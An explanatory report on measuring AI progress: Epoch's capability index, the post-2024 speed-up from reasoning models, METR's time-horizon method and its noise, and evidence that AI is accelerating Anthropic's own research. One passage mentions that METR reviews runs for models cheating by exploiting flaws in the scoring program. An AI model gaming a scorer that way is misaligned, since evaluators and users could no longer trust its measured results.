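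The size at which an ability appears also changes over time. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, almost three times as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes in design may explain the difference. One technique for teaching models to follow instructions at first worked only at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

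In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to separate the effect of time from that of compute. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded. They then checked whether models from the next few months stayed within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the limit kept rising, so later models did better with the same pretraining compute.

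A jump in a score therefore shows only that some model had the ability, in the form the test requires, by that date. The ability may be older than the test. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so GPT-3's score on it could not have dated anything earlier. A jump also doesn't show when the underlying improvement began or what caused it. PaLM's success on Word in Context in 2022 mainly dates the arrival of a larger model, while the rising limit in mathematics is evidence of better training methods. But for someone who needs the whole answer to be right, the date of the jump is what matters, even if models had been improving steadily for years.

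## Reasoning models and the faster trend after 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Over the next 21 months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Estimates of when progress sped up range from April to October 2024. Some critics doubt that an index like this can measure a rate of progress.

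### From a rumour to a public method

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can try one approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train these models with much more reinforcement learning.

The first public hint came in November 2023. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, shortly before the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) named the secret project as Q* ("Q-star").

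A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Possible OpenAI's Q-star breakthrough*, says the leaked system was very good at grade-school mathematics, but also describes the leak as refuted. Many people have since come to believe Q-star was a prototype of o1. The 2023 reports can't establish that, because they describe a result but not the method. If the two are connected, OpenAI had something working almost ten months, perhaps longer, before the public could use a reasoning model.

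The public dates are much firmer. The scores below come from the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Type | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
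| GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 never led the index, but it is the clearest evidence of where the improvement came from. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which it had released 25 days earlier, and let anyone download both. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3. According to estimates in Epoch AI's data, the additional training took about 18% as much computation as training V3. Since the base model was the same, most of the gain must have come from the additional training and from R1 working longer on each answer. R1 also shows that a second company could match OpenAI's first reasoning models within about four months.

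### How the index joins benchmarks

To compare models tested on different benchmarks, the ECI uses Ho and colleagues' S-shaped formula, which converts the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. The slope, α, determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

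| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A rise of 20 percentage points on WeirdML is therefore a much bigger improvement than the same rise on ARC-AGI.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and two units below that of the hard test, so the tests are four units apart in difficulty. Model B takes only the easy test, Model C takes only the hard one, and both score 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's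 capability equals the test's difficulty, so C is four units more capable than B.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. Because it estimates all the models' overall scores together, new results can change the scores of older models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in data through December 2025, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead by September 2026.

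### One acceleration, three dates

Epoch AI has dated the acceleration in three ways:

| Measure | Date | Change in yearly progress | How Epoch AI set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, data to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | From 8.3 to 15.5 points | Best-fitting bend in a continuous line |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster | Best-fitting bend in a continuous line |
| ECI, data to September 2026 | 12 September 2024 | From 6 to 14 points | Release of the first reasoning models |

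To estimate the April date, Epoch AI used the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines meeting at each of 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the breakpoint with the smallest squared errors. It then checked the result on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The two connected lines scored better than a single straight line in 90% of the resamples on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on a stricter one.

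The existence of a bend is thus better established than its date. The 90% range for the breakpoint runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The range is wide partly because GPT-4 held the lead for about a year, and the lack of new records in that time makes the change hard to date. Since Claude 3 Opus ended that run, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

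That range ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview, but reasoning models could still have started the acceleration. Two lines that have to meet can only approximate a sudden jump by bending before it happens. The trend lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for the others is at 132.6. The gap grows by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross about seven months earlier, in early February. A real jump in September could therefore easily produce a fitted bend in April.

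The September date has a different weakness, because Epoch AI did not estimate it from the scores. It classified seven models released up to February 2025, and every model released after GPT-4.5, as reasoning models. It then fitted a separate line to the record-setters in each group, 10 without reasoning and 13 with it, without requiring the lines to meet. The analysis shows that the two groups progressed at different rates, but it would have given September 2024 as the dividing date whatever the scores had been.

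The October date comes from METR's time horizon data, which covers a different set of models. At a 50% success rate, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, only slightly longer than the 19 minutes of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model released in June. An updated Sonnet, also without reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October. There was therefore little reason, from this series alone, to single out September, when o1-preview was released.

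Some evidence also suggests that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then by about 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5. The single figure of 6 points a year averages these two periods. Part of the difference may be error, since GPT-4's 90% range runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and a lower score for GPT-4 would make the early rise steeper. But developers were probably also improving the training of non-reasoning models in 2024. September 2024 is a good date for when the public could first use the new method, but a less certain one for when progress in general sped up.

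The estimated acceleration and its timing also depend on which data are included. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 benchmark scores from before 2023, their estimate of the acceleration fell from a factor of 1.95 to about 1.7, and the breakpoint moved from April to the middle of 2024.

### Eight curves on four measures

If progress follows a smooth upward curve, a bent line can fit the data better than a straight one even without a sudden change in the trend. The analysis behind the April date did not test this possibility. Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, tested it by comparing eight possible trends. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend at a breakpoint, and one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upwards by different amounts. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at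 a finite date.

Curves with more freedom nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data and repeated this until no models were left. The curve with the smallest typical error over the following six months ranked first. Epoch AI also removed observations one at a time, and treated any curve that did better than the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials as roughly tied with it.

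If companies release small upgrades more often, the record of the best model gains more data points in recent periods, and those periods count for more in the fit. To guard against this, Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with daily values, including a version that drew a straight line between each record and the next. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

The separate lines did best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The smooth curves that did nearly as well have no date at which the acceleration began. The separate lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because in June 2024 no forecaster outside the companies could have known that reasoning models would need their own line.

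The fourth measure, based on the second version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. In this benchmark, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

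Missing the change led to only small forecasting errors at first. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the best models of the following year.

### The size of o1's lead

The full version of o1 came out on 17 December 2024 and scores 142.67. The best non-reasoning model of that month, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores 135.16. The difference of 7.51 points equals 1.25 years of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

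The figure is rough. Between the nearest ends of the two 90% ranges, o1's lead is only 4 points, or eight months. Between the furthest ends, it is 19.4 points, or more than three years, mainly because Gemini's range extends down to 124.3. Both extremes require the two scores to be wrong in opposite directions, so the true lead is probably nearer the middle. Converting points to time also depends on the rate chosen, since reasoning models themselves gain 7.5 points in about half a year.

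Epoch AI's trend lines also separate the initial jump from the faster growth that followed. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other. When o1 came out, the gap was 6.7 points, so three months of faster growth had added two points to the initial jump. If the older trend had continued, faster growth would have added as much as the initial jump by April 2025, around the release of o3.

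The faster growth showed little sign of fading up to June 2026. The best reasoning models gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand when companies had only just begun to spend on it, so gains from the original method may have faded since, with newer advances making up the difference. By mid-August 2026 no model had overtaken Claude Fable 5, which left the best score two points below the trend but still within Epoch AI's 90% range.

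### Does a point always mean the same amount?

These calculations assume that a point on the index represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the numbers as arbitrary but the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On this view, a change in slope is meaningful even though an individual slope is not.

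Critics reply that a change in slope depends on the spacing of the scale as well. Here are two invented sets of labels for the same five models, released a year apart:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 120 | 126 | 132 | 146 | 160 |
| Second scale | 120 | 126 | 132 | 138 | 144 |

Both scales rank the models identically, but only the first shows an acceleration. Choosing between them requires knowing how much better each model is than the last, and no physical quantity measures that.

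The index gets its spacing from the logistic curve, on which going from 12% to 27% takes the same gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the second step takes about one and a half times as large a gain as the first. The two versions predicted benchmark scores about equally well, so the available scores don't show which spacing is right.

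This is a serious objection to precise figures such as 14 points a year, but a less convincing reason to dismiss the acceleration altogether. The acceleration would disappear only if a point high on the scale represented less than half as much improvement as a point lower down. A different curve would probably not distort the scale that much, because several benchmarks of different difficulty overlap at each level, but nobody can rule that out from the scores alone.

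Users' impressions are not much help in choosing a scale. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although Ho and colleagues estimate that the later step was more than one and a half times as large. They suggest that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but warn that the estimate for GPT-3 rests on sparse data.

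The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both outscored GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's analysis, even though GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 and five weeks after DeepSeek-R1. This ranking doesn't depend on the unit used to measure capability, so it is good evidence that reasoning models were ahead, even if the size of their lead is uncertain.

### Could the tests have created the bend?

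The choice of tests could largely explain why the ECI and METR's time horizon both rise faster from 2024. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used date from 2024 or later, and many of them test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, and the ECI underestimates this difference, it will overstate recent progress.

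ARC-AGI shows how much this could matter. With its estimated slope of 0.21, a rise from 25% to 72% corresponds to 10 ECI points. If the index had wrongly given it WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the same rise would have counted as 25 points. Smaller errors in this direction are plausible, because the Epoch AI method pulls the slope of a benchmark with few results towards those of the others, which makes an unusually steep benchmark look flatter than it is. METR's test suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, so its series could bend where the two sets join. The faster progress of non-reasoning models from mid-2024 would fit this explanation too.

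The measures in Epoch AI's comparison are not fully independent either. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a school mathematics contest, all of which also feed into the ECI. Agreement among the three measures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Two checks by Ho and colleagues are reassuring but limited. They refitted their scale 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and the median rate of progress hardly changed, but this tested the overall rate and not the bend. They also checked whether companies had tuned their models to particular tests. Models scored slightly higher on benchmarks that at least one leading company had reported than on the others. The gap was equal to about three points on today's index, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large.

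DeepSeek-V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so a gradual change in the tests can hardly explain R1's higher score. An error in the slopes could exaggerate the 6.6-point gap, but it could not put V3 ahead if R1 did better on most of the same benchmarks. The level shift is therefore better supported than the slope change, which depends on comparing models and tests from different years.

### Gains on tasks that a computer can check

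Epoch AI points out that the three measures where progress accelerated focus on programming and mathematics. A computer can check a final answer or run a program thousands of times during training, which makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up for work that is harder to grade, such as giving advice or writing a report.

WeirdML, the exception in Epoch AI's comparison, complicates this account because a computer can also score it automatically, yet progress on it did not speed up. Being easy to check may make a task suitable for reinforcement learning, but companies also have to train on something like it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly suggests that METR's series sped up because developers have devoted a growing share of their training data to software engineering. If so,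 part of the acceleration reflects a change in what companies worked on.

A single index can hide such a shift. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculates each model's capability using only benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to act as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Its model is less stable, however, and four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that places human performance slightly differently.

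Neither approach can show what happened in fields that nobody tested consistently. Measuring this would require benchmarks on which both GPT-4 and the models of 2026 score well above zero and well below 100%. Epoch AI says the shortage of such benchmarks is the main limit on its analysis, and it would especially like more of them outside programming and mathematics.

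## Coding agents and the length of tasks they can finish

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run programs and fix its own mistakes until a task is done. Several models released between November 2025 and February 2026 did this well enough to change the way many programmers worked. The best-known measure of such agents is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. The time horizon had risen exponentially for years, but by February 2026 the leading models solved so many of METR's longest tasks that the newest figures were very uncertain.

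### What programmers noticed

Some of the best evidence on programmers' views of AI tools comes from problems in a METR study. METR had earlier found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up study in which newer models seemed to speed developers up. The study chose at random whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do them without it. The study therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

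This evidence comes from what developers did at the time, so it doesn't depend on memory. However, it can't show when they changed their minds to the month.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, that already seemed much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) and ported a large game. Projects like these would take one person weeks or months. Cotra works at METR and specializes in measuring AI, so this reaction may not be typical of programmers.

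*The Autonomous Frontier*, a self-published account, puts the turning point earlier, with the steepest progress in November and December 2025. METR's figures show nothing unusual in those months. The horizons below are approximate and include METR's later revisions, so some differ from its first estimates. The last column gives the dates of those first estimates.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (revised) | METR's first estimate |
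|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 6 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours | 19 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6½ hours | 4 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6½ hours | 20 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 20 February 2026 |

From August to December the best horizon grew by a factor of about 1.9, roughly as METR's trend since 2023 would have predicted. The big measured jump came later, in February. If programmers did change their minds in November and December, a fairly ordinary gain may have been enough to make agents worth using for whole tasks. Programmers could also judge GPT-5.2 for themselves before METR published its first estimate, almost two months after the release.

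### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. A computer can score all of them.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the task as quickly as possible, and typically about four people try each one. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

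Next, the model attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task length, and α and β are constants fitted to that model. This is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, but human working time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. At a success rate of 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

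Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Task length | 7½ min | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

This model succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, which are a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found about the same ratio for real models.

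A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and agents usually finish a task several times faster. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the code would be faster.

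To get the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the best horizons against release dates and fits a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to eight hours in 21 months, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every seven months.

### How the doubling time fell

The original paper found that the length of tasks models could finish doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The rate for 2023 to 2025 alone was within 11% of that. Later models were ahead of this trend, and in January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which suggested that recent progress was faster still. The table gives the doubling time for three starting dates, and its last column gives the growth in one year at the new rate.

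| Models released since | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new task suite shortens the recent doubling times by about a fifth. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would explain part of the apparent speed-up. The doubling time measured since 2019 couldn't change much, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

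The starting date affects the doubling time much more than the choice of suite does. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The end date and the choice of models also matter. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. METR's old suite later gave 109 days for the whole period since 2024, shorter than either estimate, partly because it included models from that autumn.

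### Why Opus 4.6 had such a wide range

METR published its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on 20 February 2026: 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A range like this comes from having too few tasks that the model fails. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. To place the 50% point precisely, METR would need many tasks shorter than it and many longer, and the suite had hardly any longer ones.

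The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite all take 16 hours. The horizon then depends on how often the model solves them and on how quickly its success falls with length, which is β:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours | 32 hours |
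| 70% | 43 hours | 69 hours |

With 20 such tasks, luck would typically move the success rate by about 11 percentage points, so a model with a true horizon of 16 hours could easily appear to have one of 8 or 32 hours. The error is larger when the curve of success rate against task length is flatter, and the curve for Opus 4.6 was unusually flat. METR put the model's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which is a tenth of its 50% horizon instead of the usual fifth.

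The uncertainty is also greater on the high side, because the suite has many shorter tasks that limit how low the estimate can go but none long enough to rule out a horizon of 60 hours. If a model solved every task, nothing in the data would make the fitted curve come down. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the February estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

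The human times add to the problem, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### A real bend or a chance fluctuation?

Opus 4.6 appeared well above the old trend line, and many people took this as evidence that progress was accelerating. Lee thought nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real. METR's David Rein had also warned publicly, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

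*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, makes a different claim. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* divides the series into two trends, with a doubling time of about seven months at first and about 3.5 months from some point in 2024, and suggests reasoning models as the cause. This second trend doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, so it could be real even if the February jump was noise. A rough calculation from pairs of leading models helps to separate the two claims:

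| Models compared | Time horizons | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 49 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 minutes to 5 hours | 11 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 5 to 12 hours | 2½ | 2.0 |

The last row provides almost no evidence of a trend. The bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was almost certainly better, because both models took the same tests and their estimates therefore share most of their errors, but the two estimates can't establish a rate of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same month as Opus 4.6, had a horizon only about half as long.

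The row before it is much better evidence because it covers 11 months and ends before the suite was close to its limit. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 170 minutes, the bottom of its published range, the doubling time from o1 would be a little over five months, which is still faster than the trend before GPT-4.

Nguyen and Fithian challenge a more fundamental assumption of METR's, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in the data, whose shape was fitted to the results. On held-out data, their versions predicted success better than METR's method. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than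 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2024. The best models' horizon was still about 4 minutes early that year, the same as GPT-4's, but the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 30 minutes by October. A small improvement in ability could have produced most of that rise. The trend since 2024 starts in this stretch, so its doubling time of 89 days probably exaggerates how quickly the models improved, and a breakpoint in 2024 may be partly due to the tasks. The progress from o1 to Opus 4.5 is harder to attribute to the tasks because it took place above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to METR's assumption.

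Another possible source of error is the estimate of how long each task takes people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed times. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same.

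An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

The horizon probably grew faster after 2024 than before 2023, although the exact date of the change is uncertain. In early 2026 there was no good way to tell whether growth had sped up again.

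### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

The obvious remedy was to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to do it.

It is also unclear what counts as a very long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Cotra argues that most large software projects can be partly divided in the same way. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month's work on an online shop splits fairly naturally into parts such as a checkout page and an inventory panel. If agents can reliably do two-week tasks and also divide up the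 work, they might manage projects of almost any size, and a longer horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that a list of tickets doesn't capture. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used tasks with much longer estimated human times and added more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time is close to the 3.8 months between o1 and Opus 4.5, and much longer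 than the two months between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. So the faster trend seems to have lasted, while the extra acceleration in February was probably mostly noise. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks have changed again.

METR's staff, rather than a program, scored some of the open-ended tasks. They asked models to design new tests of AI ability and considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a handful of verbal grades can't yield a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

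Other tests on real work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies. A week-long horizon on METR's suite is therefore good evidence that a model can finish long software tasks with a clear test of success, but much weaker evidence that it can do a week of an employee's ordinary work.

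## Accelerations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal data

AI companies hold data that outsiders rarely see, including test scores for unreleased models and the pretraining loss of their base models. Some of it became public in November 2026, when METR was struggling to measure the newest models with its own tests. Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before since October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026. Researchers disagree about the causes, especially about how much AI systems contributed by helping to build their successors.

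### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews with employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of the data, which adds records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

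In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, gives the two slopes that METR fitted. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, so the last year brought roughly two years of earlier progress. Other choices of data and method give quite different answers:

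| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit to the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's fit with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the method is wrong. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the estimate's uncertainty. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

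METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, some of its speed-up came from catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models' scores were too high, which makes later progress look slower than it was, and 1.4 is too low.

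Anthropic knew about the acceleration before the public did. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

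Close readers could have learned of the speed-up by late September, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. Most people heard of it on 5 November, when the Associated Press reported METR's finding in a story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That was 13 months after the point where METR's two trend lines divide.

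### What METR could not publish or settle

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) and details of possible bottlenecks. Seeing this evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

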